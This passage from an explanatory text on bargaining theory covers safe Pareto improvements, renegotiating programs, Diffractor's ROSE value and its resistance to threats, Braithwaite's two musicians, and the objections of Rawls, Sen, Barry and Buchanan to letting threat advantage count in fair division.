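| Both "swerve" | (3,3) | (4,4) |

If Alice alone writes "dare", for example, Bob concedes and she gives him 3 of her 8. If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This only changes the scale, so the players face the same strategic choice as before and should write the words that match what they would have done. Neither ends up worse off, whatever they would have done.

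The argument assumes that players never use an option that is always worse than another, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. The commitments must also be binding. In an earlier paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), Sauerberg and Oesterheld studied commitments that others can verify afterwards. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), Oesterheld and Conitzer use similar assumptions to study a third party who chooses which game a group will play but cannot predict which equilibrium the group will reach.

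Many games do not allow such an improvement. In ordinary Chicken, without the option to concede, (5,1) and (1,5) are both on the Pareto frontier, so neither outcome can be made better for one driver without making it worse for the other. Alice's payoffs of 5 and 1 must therefore stay the same. Rescaling that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves all of them unchanged, so the crash cannot become less harmful. Payments between the drivers would not help, because both outcomes already have the largest possible total.

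The main new results of the 2026 paper concern ways around this limit. Surprisingly, letting players destroy some of their own payoff makes improvements possible in additional games, because they can then match the required scale exactly. Payments between players help in more cases, and in randomly generated games they made improvements substantially more frequent and larger.

Bringing in an outsider makes an improvement possible in almost every non-constant-sum game, where the total payoff varies between outcomes. In the version of Chicken where a crash gives each driver −10, the drivers could promise the outsider that if both write "dare", they will not crash but will take actions worth 6 in total and pay the outsider 26. This leaves them with a total of −20, the same as a crash. An outsider who expects both to write "dare" 10% of the time would pay up to 2.6 for this promise. If the drivers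 share that sum equally, each gains 1.3 whatever they write.

### Agreeing on which improvement to use

There may be several safe Pareto improvements, and the parties may prefer different ones. Choosing between them is then a new bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution for players who act through computer programs that can read each other's code.

In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first time slot gives their principals payoffs of 3 and 1, the second gives 1 and 3, and the third gives 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each assistant may hold out for its own principal's favourite slot because it expects the other to yield. A renegotiating program works out what would happen if both sides used their original programs. If the result is inefficient and both programs accept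 the same improvement, such as meeting in the third slot, they carry it out. Otherwise they act as the original programs would have.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that every player can add renegotiation to their program without expecting to lose by it, provided they are certain the others will not punish them for it, for example by treating it as weakness. This condition requires a program that would have held out against a stubborn opponent to hold out just as firmly against one that is also willing to renegotiate.

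Each program can announce a set of acceptable outcomes that depends on the other's program, so that neither has to guess a single improvement the other will accept. Under a similar assumption about punishment, players are then willing to accept enough outcomes to guarantee each of them at least their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the scheduling game, that payoff is 1 for each player. A player who offered more than this might lose the chance of a better deal, and DiGiovanni and colleagues show that no higher guarantee holds in general.

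The value of this guarantee depends on the game. In Chicken, it replaces a crash with an outcome that gives each driver at least 1. If Alice and Bob are dividing 100 and get nothing without a deal, one efficient outcome gives everything to Alice and another gives everything to Bob. Each player's lowest efficient payoff is therefore 0, the same as if the talks failed.

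## What are ROSE values, and how far do they resist threats?

The ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value is a way to divide the gains in games with transferable utility, designed so that players do not benefit from making certain threats. Diffractor, the pseudonymous critic of the coco value, introduced it on the forum LessWrong in September 2022. The proofs appeared in a forum post rather than a peer-reviewed paper, and Diffractor presents the value as a candidate that may still need to be replaced.

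### When only Bob can act

In the simplest case, Bob chooses an action and Alice can do nothing except pay him. Suppose he controls a dam above her mill.

| Bob's action | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigate his own field | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Send the water to the mill | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Flood Alice's cellar | −20 | 4 | −16 |

Sending the water to the mill gives the largest total, 10, so Alice and Bob only have to settle what she pays him for it. Under ROSE, Bob gets 5, the most he could have got without her, and Alice gets the other 5. She therefore pays him 3, or a cent more so that he strictly prefers the deal. Under the coco value, Bob threatens to flood the cellar, which would put him 24 ahead of her, so he gets 17 and she gets −7.

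A more obvious remedy, letting Bob fall back on whatever he likes best and then splitting the surplus equally, is discontinuous. Bob would fall back on irrigating, which leads to 2.5 for Alice and 7.5 for Bob. If the value of flooding to Bob rises from 4.99 to 5.01, his fallback switches from irrigating to flooding, and Alice's payoff drops from 2.5 to about −7.5. Under ROSE, the same change lowers her payoff by 0.01. Diffractor wants continuity because Alice could cancel a tiny change in Bob's preferences with a tiny payment, so the change should not lower her payoff by much.

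### The five axioms and the proof

For games in which only Bob acts, Diffractor proves that ROSE is the only division that satisfies five axioms:

- Security: neither player gets less than their maximin payoff.
- Pareto optimality: the payoffs add up to the largest available total.
- Duplicate actions: adding or removing a copy of an existing action changes nothing.
- Monotonicity for Bob: an extra action never lowers his payoff.
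- Threat resistance: nothing changes if Bob gets buttons that destroy his own or Alice's utility at no cost, whatever else he does.

The proof builds up a different game and then turns it into the original one. In the dam example, it has four steps.

1. Give Bob a new action, R, that yields exactly (5,5), and remove every original action that gives Alice less than 5. Only R and the mill remain. Bob can guarantee himself 5 by choosing R. Alice gets at least 5 whatever he does, provided she refuses to pay. Since no outcome totals more than 10, the division must be (5,5).
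2. Give Bob the buttons. By threat resistance, the division stays the same.
3. Return the two missing actions. Bob could already produce the same payoffs as irrigating by choosing R and destroying 5 of Alice's utility. He could match flooding by choosing R and destroying 25 of hers and 1 of his own. Both actions are therefore duplicates, and the division stays the same.
4. Take away R and the buttons, which leaves the original game. Bob has lost options, so by monotonicity he gets no more than 5. He can still secure 5 by irrigating, so he gets exactly 5. By Pareto optimality, Alice gets the other 5.

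The proof uses monotonicity only for the one player who has a choice, and it does not use continuity. Monotonicity is the axiom that Diffractor blames for the coco value's response to threats.

### Two active players

If both players can act, the calculation uses each side's extractable surplus. Suppose that Alice commits to a move and Bob can respond however he likes. She can pay him to respond in the way that makes their total as large as possible, and he will agree if he gets at least as much as his best selfish response would give him. The move therefore earns her

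(largest total after her move) − (the most Bob could then get alone).

Her extractable surplus S1 is the largest value of this difference over all her moves, including lotteries. Bob's, S2, is defined in the same way with the roles reversed. If T is the largest total in the game, the ROSE values are

(T + S1 − S2)/2 for Alice and (T − S1 + S2)/2 for Bob.

The formula has the same structure as the coco value's, but it compares what each side could extract instead of how far each could get ahead. In the burn game, Alice's moves have the following effects.

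| Alice's move | Largest total | Most Bob could get alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Burn | −6 | −5 | −1 |

Lotteries do not improve on defecting, so Alice can extract 4. Bob can also extract 4 by defecting, and each player gets (8 + 4 − 4)/2 = 4. If burning left Bob with −105 instead of −5, the last row would read −106, −105 and −1, and the values would still be 4 each. The extra loss of 100 lowers both the total and Bob's best payoff by 100, so the difference between them stays at −1.

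ROSE also gives Alice much less reason to change her preferences than an equilibrium fallback does. If she came to value burning at 2, she would get 7.5 with an equilibrium fallback. Under ROSE, her extractable surplus would stay at 4, while Bob's would fall to 3.75 because he would have to give her a little more to get her cooperation, and she would get 4.125.

### Deciding who moves first

Diffractor also describes the two-player value as the average of two initiative games, in which one player moves first. The first mover takes the extractable surplus. The second mover then proposes the plan with the largest total, T, guarantees the first mover that surplus, and keeps the rest. If Alice goes first, she gets S1 and Bob gets T − S1. If Bob goes first, he gets S2 and Alice gets T − S2. A fair coin toss decides the order, so each player's expected payoff is the ROSE value.

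This description shows why neither player gets less than their maximin payoff. If Alice goes first, she can choose her safest move and pay Bob nothing. If she goes second, Bob has to leave her at least the payoff she would get from her best response to his move.

The second mover must see only the probabilities in the first mover's lottery, not its result. A zero-sum game from Alex Mennen shows why. Alice and Bob each name heads or tails, and Alice wins 1 from Bob if they match and loses 1 to him if they don't. She can also pass, which wins her 0.5 from him. With optimal play she gets 0.5, because Bob can hold her to that by randomising. If the second mover could see the actual choice, Alice would get 0.5 by going first and 1 by going second, an average of 0.75. If she sees only that Bob will toss a fair coin, her best move is to pass, so she gets 0.5 in either position.

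A more important assumption is that the second mover chooses the best response to the first mover's action. Bob could instead adopt a policy for responding to each of Alice's possible moves, to influence which one she chooses. She could adopt a policy for responding to his policies, and so on. According to Diffractor, players at these higher levels converge on threatening as much harm as possible unless the other side gives in, so the initiative games stop at the lowest level. Stopping there excludes the advance commitments that make burning attractive, but it doesn't explain why a player who can make them would refrain.

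The ROSE value can reward a player for having fewer options. In Chicken, it gives both drivers 3 if both can steer. If Alice's car has no steering wheel, only Bob has a choice. The most he can get is 1, so he gets 1 and Alice gets 5. This fits Diffractor's judgement of the case, but Alice would also go from 3 to 5 if she threw away a working steering wheel.

The neighbours in Kalai and Kalai's example face the same incentive. ROSE gives them 3 each if both can water the lawn, but if Bob's sprinkler is broken, ROSE gives Alice 1 and Bob 5.

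### Three or more players

The obvious way to extend the two-player value to more than two players is to use it for contests between coalitions and then apply the Shapley value, as Harsanyi did. Diffractor found that this can leave a player with less than their maximin payoff. In the counterexample, a bomb in a shared house will explode unless someone puts a dollar into it. Diffractor treats the bomb as a player that gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't.

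Suppose Alice and Bob live there, and the house is worth 10 to each of them if it survives and nothing otherwise. The largest possible total is 19. The bomb can guarantee itself 0 by exploding, but the Shapley version assigns it −1/3, and would assign it −0.8 if there were nine residents.

The problem arises when the bomb joins after one resident but before the other. If Alice faces Bob and the bomb as a single team, that team wants the house to survive, because Bob's gain of 10 exceeds the bomb's loss of 1. Alice therefore bears none of the bomb's loss and can extract 10. If the bomb joins her side, its loss counts against her team, which can extract only 9, so the bomb's contribution is −1.

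The many-player ROSE value avoids this by putting the players in a random order and letting them respond one at a time. For each k, let W(k) be the most that the first k players can extract together after paying those behind them just enough to go along. The player in position k receives

W(k) − W(k − 1),

where W(0) is 0 and W(n), for all n players, is the largest total. The ROSE value is the average of these payments over every possible order.

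With three players, the first two choose their moves to maximize the difference between the largest total after they have moved and what the third could then get alone. W(2) is this maximum difference. For W(1), we calculate the most that the first two could extract from the third after the first player moves, and subtract what the second could have extracted from the third without the first. W(1) is the largest value of this difference that the first player can achieve.

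In the order Alice, bomb, Bob, Alice now has to pay the bomb 1 herself, because the bomb no longer responds as part of a team with Bob. W(1) and W(2) are both 9, so the bomb gets 0 instead of −1. It also gets 0 in every other order, and the residents get 9.5 each on average.

Calculating the average exactly quickly becomes impractical, since ten players can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. One could estimate it from a random sample of orders, but Diffractor leaves open how to calculate the payments efficiently even for a single order.

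### What has a proof and what does not

The main theorem extends threat resistance to any number of players. Suppose each player gets buttons that can destroy the utility of any other player, up to some limit for each pair. Some players' buttons may be much more powerful than others', and some may be useless. As long as pressing a button doesn't lower the player's own utility and the player can combine it with any ordinary move, adding the buttons does not change any ROSE value.

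Diffractor also proves that every player gets at least their maximin payoff and that the values add up to the largest possible total. A small change in payoffs moves the values by at most a fixed multiple of its size, though the multiple grows with the number of players. No player gets more than the highest payoff available to them in the game without payments. Diffractor finds this limit puzzling, since a player who can do a great deal for others might seem to deserve more.

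ROSE distributes the largest total payoff the players can achieve, treats interchangeable players alike, and gives nothing to a player who neither affects nor receives any payoff. When unrelated games are combined, it gives each player the sum of their values in the separate games. These are four of the five axioms that uniquely determine Harsanyi's value. Since ROSE differs from Harsanyi's value, it must violate the fifth, balanced threats.

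Uniqueness is less secure. Diffractor later reported that the proof for the dam case can be adapted to two active players, but the axioms it needs are not obvious enough to be satisfying.

Solutions have also not been proven to exist for games without transferable utility. Diffractor's method for these games starts with a point on the Pareto frontier. The slope there gives an exchange rate between the players' utilities, as if they shared an imaginary currency. One then calculates the values in that currency and converts them back into utilities. If the result is the original point, that point is an equilibrium.

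Diffractor proves that such a point exists for a broad class of values, but ROSE does not meet one of the proof's conditions. The condition is that a player whose utility has almost no weight in the imaginary currency must still earn something by benefiting others. Under ROSE, the others pay only the minimum needed to get the player's help, and this amount shrinks to zero as the weight does. Diffractor hoped to repair the proof.

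### Bargaining without payments

Applied to an ordinary bargaining problem, the method produces what Diffractor calls ROSE points. M1 is the most Alice can get while Bob receives at least his disagreement payoff, and M2 is the most Bob can get while Alice receives at least hers. A point x on the Pareto frontier is a ROSE point if it is the midpoint of a line segment that touches the frontier at x without crossing it and runs from where Alice gets M1 to where Bob gets M2. The segment represents transfers between Alice and Bob at the exchange rate at x, and its ends are the results if Alice or Bob, respectively, has the initiative.

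In the earlier example of a frontier with a corner, 2x1 + x2 and x1 + 2x2 can each be at most 12. If no outcome gives either player less than 0 and d is (0,0), M1 and M2 are both 6. The line 2x1 + x2 = 12 runs from (6,0) to (3,6), and its midpoint, (4.5,3), is a ROSE point because it lies on the frontier. By symmetry, (3,4.5) is one too. At the corner, a line with slope −1 runs from (6,2) to (2,6) and has its midpoint at (4,4), which is the third ROSE point. The Nash solution selects only (4,4).

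Now suppose a breakdown would leave Bob with −100 instead of 0, while the possible agreements stay the same. The Nash solution moves from (4,4) to (6,0), Alice's best outcome. The ROSE points don't move, because the fallback affects them only by limiting the most each side can ask for, and Alice could already ask for 6.

ROSE values offer only limited protection against threats. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100. If the disagreement point d is (0,0), each gets 50. If Bob's fallback drops to −20, each still gets 50 as long as no agreement can leave him below zero. But if an agreement can make him pay Alice from his own money, she could ask for as much as 120, so she gets 60 and he gets 40, as under the Nash solution. Raising Alice's fallback to 20 instead also gives 60 and 40, because Bob can then ask for no more than 80.

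Every ROSE point is at least as good for both players as the random-dictator point, which is the expected result of tossing a coin to decide whose favourite outcome they carry out. Each player's favourite is chosen from the outcomes that leave the other at least the disagreement payoff. The line through a ROSE point never passes below the frontier, so at the point on the line where Alice gets M1, Bob gets at least as much as he does at her favourite outcome. The same holds for Alice where Bob gets M2. The ROSE point is the midpoint between these two points, so it is at least as good for both players as the midpoint between the two favourites, which is the random-dictator point. In the example, the random-dictator point is (3,3), and all three ROSE points give each player at least 3. The Nash solution does not guarantee this much, and gives Bob 0 when his fallback is −100.

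### Choosing between several ROSE points

When there are three ROSE points, the players still have to choose one. Diffractor suggests bargaining again, with each player guaranteed the payoff from their worst ROSE point. In the example, that makes (3,3) the new disagreement point. The most either player can now ask for is 4.5, and the ROSE points are (4.125,3.75), (4,4) and (3.75,4.125). Another round raises the disagreement point to (3.75,3.75), and the next raises it to about (3.94,3.94). If the talks stop at any stage, the players have little left to gain.

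Soileau (2008), in *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat*, studied a similar procedure that needs no initial disagreement point. If two players fail to agree, a lottery picks one of them to choose the outcome. If several outcomes are equally good for that player, they must choose the one that is best for the other. Neither player should accept less than their expected payoff from this lottery, so one can discard any outcome that gives either player less and repeat the reasoning with those that remain. Soileau proves that the remaining set always shrinks to a single point. In the example with the corner, the successive fallbacks are the same as those above and converge on (4,4).

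That proof covers two players and assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, so discarding outcomes does not affect the solution. Diffractor has not proved that repeated ROSE bargaining converges in general, and it is unclear how the procedure would work with more than two players. The procedure also requires everyone to keep the guarantees from earlier rounds. If a player could still threaten to destroy the whole agreement over the last small difference, that would undo the progress from earlier rounds.

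### Threats that depend on what Bob does

The destruction-button theorem covers only harm that a player can add equally to every outcome. If Alice's option to burn is replaced with a move that gives (5,0) when Bob cooperates and (−1,−5) when he defects, the theorem no longer applies, because the move harms Bob only when he defects.

If Alice makes this move, the largest total is 5 and the most Bob can get alone is 0, so she can extract 5 instead of 4. Bob can still extract 4. The ROSE values are therefore 4.5 for Alice and 3.5 for Bob, compared with 4 each without the threat. The coco value gives her 6 and him 2.

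Making this threat more severe gains Alice little under the coco value and nothing under ROSE. If Bob got −105 by defecting, he would cooperate in the coco value's hypothetical contest and end up only 5 behind her, so her coco value would rise from 6 to 6.5. ROSE would still give her 4.5. Under ROSE, the move helps her by lowering Bob's best selfish payoff from 1 to 0, and a harsher threat can't lower it further because he can always get 0 by cooperating. A player can never extract more under ROSE than their own highest payoff in the game without payments, which is 5 here. ROSE therefore limits the reward for inventing conditional threats but does not remove it, since Alice would still spend up to 0.5 to acquire this one.

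If Bob had the mirror image of Alice's move, both would extract 5 and their values would return to 4 each. Any money they had spent on their threats would be wasted, as in an arms race under the coco value, but each would have had less reason to spend it.

Excluding these moves as well would be difficult, because conditional threats are hard to distinguish from conditional rewards. Suppose that, instead of the threat, Alice has a move that works like defecting except that it gives Bob a small bonus, 1 instead of 0, if he cooperates, without lowering her own payoff. The largest total after the move is 6 and Bob's best selfish payoff is 1, so she can again extract 5. The values are 4.5 and 3.5, the same as with the threat. The formula depends only on the gap between the total and Bob's best selfish payoff, and Alice can widen that gap by making cooperation better or by making defection worse.

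It's also not clear that a rule should ignore every conditional threat. One commenter on the proposal gives the example of a homeowner who will defend her gold against a thief. Her defence harms him only if he tries to steal, so it has the same form as Alice's threat. A rule that ignored it would calculate the thief's share as if he could take the gold unopposed. To treat the two cases differently, the rule would need information about who owns what, which the payoffs don't include.

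### How does an honest baker make a profit?

Another commenter objects that ROSE gives too little to people who help others. In the commenter's example, Bob has baked a loaf that is worth $5 to Alice, and he can only give it to her or throw it away. The most he can get on his own is 0, so under ROSE Alice pays him nothing, or one cent if he needs a reason to act, which doesn't cover his ingredients. The coco value would set the price at $2.50.

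The commenter's own reply is to make the agreement earlier. If Bob calls before he bakes and the ingredients cost $1, he can get $0 by not baking, so Alice must promise him at least $1. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want bread, she can promise to pay $2 if she does. This covers his costs on average, but he still gets no share of the gain, and $4 of the loaf's value goes to Alice. If people differ in how much they want bread, or cannot commit in advance, the parties also have to decide which possible buyers should bear the cost.

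The result changes if Bob can make the sale conditional. Suppose he and Alice each name a price, and he hands over the bread only if the prices match. Bob can extract 5 by insisting on $5 or no sale, and Alice can extract 5 by insisting on paying nothing. They now split the gain evenly and trade at $2.50. Diffractor gets the same even split for a widget worth $5 to its seller and $13 to the buyer, where the ROSE price is $9.

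But when Bob the baker refuses to hand over bread he has no use for, he hurts Alice without helping himself, and he does it only if she will not pay. His refusal therefore has the same structure as a conditional threat. A rule that ignored all such moves would bring his price back down to one cent, so anyone who wants him to earn more has to let some of them affect the price. He presumably differs from an extortionist because he has the right to withhold the bread, which again depends on facts outside the payoff table.

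Diffractor acknowledges the problem with conditional threats and later commented that they had found a different rule that provably avoids it, but that much work remained. The comment includes no formula or proof. The posts on Diffractor's author page after the one on ROSE are about robust optimisation and updateless decision theory. As of September 2025, Diffractor's profile listed only the original series on bargaining, with no successor to ROSE.

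## Should the power to threaten count in a fair division?

ROSE and the other proposals for resisting threats are based on the assumption that no one should gain by making threats. Philosophers have argued about this since 1954, when Richard Braithwaite gave a lecture at Cambridge about two neighbours, a classical pianist named Luke and a jazz trumpeter named Matthew, who disturb each other with their music. In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, Braithwaite (1955) used game theory to work out how an arbitrator should divide the evenings between them. His solution gives Matthew 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's, partly because Matthew minds less than Luke does when both play at once.

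### Luke and Matthew

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives the following payoffs, with Luke's first. Each man's scale runs from 0 for his worst outcome to 1 for his best.

| | Matthew is silent | Matthew plays |
|---|---|---|
| Luke is silent | (1/6, 0) | (1/2, 1) |
| Luke plays | (1, 2/9) | (0, 1/9) |

Both men most like to play alone, and their second choice is to listen to the other, so they should take turns. Luke prefers silence to both of them playing, while Matthew has the opposite preference. The arbitrator has to choose the fraction t of evenings on which Luke plays. Matthew plays on the rest, so their average payoffs are (1 + t)/2 for Luke and 1 − 7t/9 for Matthew.

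Braithwaite found his solution geometrically, using a parabola, and added an algebraic treatment in an appendix. The calculation has three steps.

1. Put the utilities on a common scale. Each man has a cautious strategy, which secures his maximin payoff, and a hostile strategy, which holds the other man to his. Luke plays with probability 1/4 if he is cautious and 9/10 if he is hostile. For Matthew the probabilities are 1/5 and 5/8. If Matthew is cautious, Luke gains 0.368 by switching from his cautious to his hostile strategy. If Luke is cautious, Matthew gains 0.307 from the same switch. Braithwaite assumed that these gains are equally large, so 1 unit for Matthew counts as much as 1.2 units for Luke.
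2. Find the fallback. Each man chooses the action that does most for his position relative to the other on the common scale. For both men that action is to play, whatever the other does. The disagreement point is therefore (0, 1/9).
3. Give both men the same gain over the fallback. This requires (1 + t)/2 = 1.2 × (8/9 − 7t/9), so t is 17/43.

The first step is the hardest to defend, because nothing in the two men's preferences shows that the two switches matter equally to them. The second step gives Matthew his threat advantage. If his values for silence and simultaneous playing were swapped, to 1/9 for silence and 0 for simultaneous playing, the same calculation would give Luke 21 of the 43 evenings and Matthew 22, so Matthew gains four evenings by preferring simultaneous playing to silence.

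Neither man would want to carry out this fallback if the talks failed. If Matthew is playing, Luke can raise his own payoff from 0 to 1/2 by stopping. If Luke is playing, Matthew can raise his from 1/9 to 2/9 by stopping. Both men are therefore making threats, if a threat is an action that someone would take only to affect the bargain.

### Other rules and other fallbacks

In Nash's variable-threat game, both men again threaten to play, but the division is much more unequal. If t is the share of evenings on which Luke plays, the Nash product is proportional to (1 + t)(8 − 7t). This is largest when t is 1/14, so Luke plays on only about 3 evenings in 43. He gets so few because he likes listening to Matthew. An agreement under which Luke never plays still gives him half of his largest possible gain, while one under which Matthew never plays gives Matthew only an eighth of his.

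The next table shows how many of 43 evenings Luke gets, to the nearest evening, under three rules and three fallbacks. It includes the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution because the philosopher David Gauthier defends a similar rule.

| Fallback | Equal gains on Braithwaite's scale | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play | 17 | 3 | 16 |
| Neither plays | 26 | 13 | 19 |
| Each gets his maximin payoff | 25 | 17 | 19 |

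An equal split would ignore the fallback and give each man 21.5 evenings. If the fallback is silence instead of noise, Luke does better under every rule, and on Braithwaite's scale the division is exactly reversed. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions favour Matthew even then, so his advantage under those rules comes partly from the men's other preferences.

The two fallbacks also correspond to different house rules. If residents may play whenever they like, both men can play when the talks fail, but if each needs the other's consent, the result is silence. Matthew's power to threaten therefore depends on a rule about noise, and we might expect a theory of justice to determine what that rule should be.

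### The objections of Rawls and Sen

The political philosopher John Rawls considered Braithwaite's solution and rejected the idea behind it. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) writes that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". He compares this rule to trial by combat, which also ranks competing claims by producing winners and losers. He argues that people accept principles of justice to avoid settling their claims by force and cunning, so the ranking should depend on relevant facts about people, not on their social position or ability to intimidate others.

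Rawls then changes the instruments, making Matthew a jazz drummer who does not care whether Luke plays, and Luke a violinist who plays sonatas. Matthew can now get his best outcome by drumming every evening, so no agreement about the evenings can offer him more. Braithwaite's method lets him play as often as he likes. Rawls concludes that the method lacks a morally acceptable status quo to start from.

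The drummer would play every evening even if Luke lived elsewhere, so he is not really making a threat and passes the test that the trumpeter fails. Requiring the fallback to be an equilibrium prevents Alice from profiting by her threat to burn, but it would still let the drummer play every evening. Rawls's objection therefore applies to any bargain that starts from an unacceptable position, whether or not anyone has made a threat.

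According to Rawls, the economist Amartya Sen argued in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that Nash's solution is ethically defective in a similar way. Suppose, for example, that a worker and an employer can produce 100 together. Without a deal, the employer can hire someone else and make 60, while the worker gets nothing. The Nash solution gives the worker 20 and the employer 80. If an unemployment benefit of 30 became available, the worker would get 35. The Nash solution may predict both wages correctly, but as a standard of fairness it would imply that 20 is a fair wage for a worker with no benefit, and that the same work deserves 35 once the benefit exists.

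Rawls's own solution is the original position, an imagined situation in which people choose principles without knowing their social position, their talents or their conception of a good life. Any of them could threaten to hold out for better terms, but would not know which terms were better for them. If they reach no agreement, everyone pursues their own interests as they please. Nobody can use this no-agreement point as leverage, because nobody knows whether they would do better or worse there than the others.

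Rawls later made equal division the benchmark for judging gains. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) quotes passages in which he contrasts this with measuring everyone's gains from an existing society where property is very unequal, largely through luck. Suppose the poor have 5 and the rich have 40. A change to 6 and 41 benefits everyone, but it leaves the poor worse off than an equal division of 10 each would. Rawls's difference principle requires inequalities to work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, so he would prefer 15 and 20 to both the equal division and a division of 12 and 30.

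### Mutual advantage or impartiality?

In *Theories of Justice*, the political theorist Brian Barry starts his discussion with the same two musicians and distinguishes two accounts of justice. In the first, justice as mutual advantage, people accept limits on pursuing their own interests because everyone benefits from those limits. Hobbes's social contract is the classic example. In the second, justice as impartiality, which Barry prefers, just rules are those that people could accept from a point of view that favours no one in particular. Rawls's original position is one way of describing such a point of view.

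Threat advantage fits naturally into the first account but not the second. If justice consists of terms that benefit each party, whether a party benefits depends on what it would have had without those terms. From an impartial point of view, Matthew's tolerance of noise might matter in deciding how much a noisy evening harms him, but his ability to make Luke miserable gives him no claim to more evenings.

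There is nevertheless a serious argument for mutual advantage. If Luke and Matthew care only about their own payoffs, telling Matthew that an equal split is fair gives him no reason to accept it. An arbitrator can give him a reason by pointing out that he would do worse without an agreement. That reason depends on what would happen if the talks failed, so a theory addressed to purely self-interested people has to start from that outcome. A fairer baseline would not help, because Matthew could reasonably ask why he should care about a situation that would never occur.

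A similar argument applies to people who do have moral views but disagree deeply about them. If Luke thinks everyone is entitled to quiet and Matthew thinks everyone is entitled to play, they cannot agree on an impartial baseline either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Ryan Muldoon and Michael Moehler use Nash's bargaining problem to look for rules under which such people could live together peacefully. Moehler also requires payoffs to reach a minimum threshold, so his theory does not leave everything to bargaining power.

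### Would a fairer agreement last?

Supporters of mutual advantage can also argue that people will not keep an agreement that ignores power. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes considers the Foole, who sees no reason to keep a promise once the other side has kept theirs. Hobbes replies that nobody will make agreements with a known promise-breaker. David Hume similarly argued that people keep promises to preserve the trust they will need later. Both answers assume that the promise-breaker needs other people's cooperation. If a powerful party can do better without it, an agreement that gives that party too little is likely to collapse, and the weaker side may suffer most. Luke, for example, gets 0 if both men play every evening, but about 0.54 even under the very unequal Nash division.

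This consideration supports contracts that are equilibria, because each party to such a contract has a reason to comply as long as the others do. The economist Ken Binmore uses Nash's bargaining solution in his theory of the social contract, and he combines classical game theory with evolutionary models of how behaviour spreads through a population.

In Luke and Matthew's case, however, stability is no reason to prefer Braithwaite's division to an equal one. On Luke's evenings, Matthew gets 2/9 by staying silent and 1/9 by joining in. On Matthew's evenings, Luke gets 1/2 by staying silent and 0 by joining in. Neither can gain by breaking the schedule on any evening, so every division of the evenings is an equilibrium. Every division also gives each man more than his maximin payoff, which is 3/8 for Luke and 1/5 for Matthew. Matthew could try to change an equal split by playing on Luke's evenings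 until Luke gave some of them up. But he would lose 1/9 each time, and it would work only if Luke expected him to continue.

The drummer is different, because he does better by drumming on every evening the schedule gives Luke. Luke can't punish him by playing at the same time, since the drummer doesn't mind. Without payments or outside enforcement, no schedule that gives Luke an evening to himself will last. The argument from stability is therefore strongest in the case Rawls uses to object to letting threats count.

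Societies usually have more ways of enforcing an agreement than two neighbours do. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson found that cooperation can survive if enough people are willing to punish those who break a norm, even when doing so leaves the punishers worse off. The same willingness can stabilise almost any other norm. The other residents could sustain an equal split by refusing to tolerate drumming on Luke's evenings, but they could also sustain a rule that gave the drummer every evening. The need for stability can rule out some agreements, but many others often remain, and impartial reasons can help in choosing among them without making the agreement less secure.

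### Predicting a division and justifying it

"Matthew will get 26 evenings" is a prediction that observation can test, whereas "Matthew should get 26 evenings" is a recommendation. If real neighbours usually divided their evenings equally, the prediction would be wrong, but Braithwaite could still maintain his recommendation. Conversely, Rawls's objection gives no reason to doubt that people with a threat advantage get more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related distinction between using game theory to explain moral practices and using it to justify them.

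The evidence for the prediction is mixed. Anbarci and Feltovich's subjects took less advantage of better fallbacks than the theory predicts, but they couldn't make threats. An evolutionary model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms suggests one reason equal division might be common. People meet in random pairs, and each person claims a third, a half or two thirds of some good. Both get what they claimed if the claims add up to no more than the whole, and otherwise both get nothing. Claims that earn more than average become more common. From most initial mixes of claims, the whole population ends up claiming half.

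But the model has another stable outcome, in which half the population claims one third and the other half claims two thirds. Both types get one third on average, while a newcomer who claimed half would get only a quarter. Everyone does worse than in a population that divides equally, but nobody can gain by changing only their own claim. The players in this model also all have the same power, so it cannot show whether a norm of equal division would survive if some players could make much stronger threats than others.

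An accurate explanation of why a practice lasts may not justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses honour killings of people outside the group, which may deter future insults by showing that the group will take revenge, especially where public institutions are weak. This helps explain why such norms survive, but the killings violate the victims' rights and can start cycles of violence.

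The argument from stability uses a prediction to limit what one can sensibly recommend, so it depends on what an arbitrator can enforce. The umpire who enforces threats in Nash's model could also hold Matthew to an equal split, and so wouldn't need to reward his threat to make him comply. The argument is stronger in Abreu and Pearce's model, where outsiders enforce only contracts both sides have accepted. Matthew can then refuse to sign, so Luke has to offer him enough to change his mind.

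## Can bargaining start from a position free of coercion?

Rawls objected that Braithwaite's method lacked a morally acceptable starting point. Two later social contract theorists disagreed about whether a bargain needs one. The economist James Buchanan, in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), lets people bargain from whatever they can take and defend by force. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1986 that the starting point must exclude whatever people have gained by making others worse off, and that even purely self-interested people have a reason to insist on this.

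### Buchanan's natural distribution

In the chapter "Constitutional Contract" of his book, Buchanan imagines two people on an island without law. Each divides his effort between producing food, guarding it and stealing from the other. Eventually they reach a point where neither can do better by changing only his own division of effort. Buchanan calls the resulting holdings the "natural distribution", a term he takes from Winston Bush. This fallback is an equilibrium, so it excludes threats such as burning in the burn game, but it includes everything people gain by force.

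Once they reach this point, both can gain by agreeing to disarm and spending the effort on production instead. In an example from the next chapter, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, A has 10 units and B has 2 in anarchy, and disarmament gives them 15 and 7. Each gains 5, which is an equal split of the surplus.

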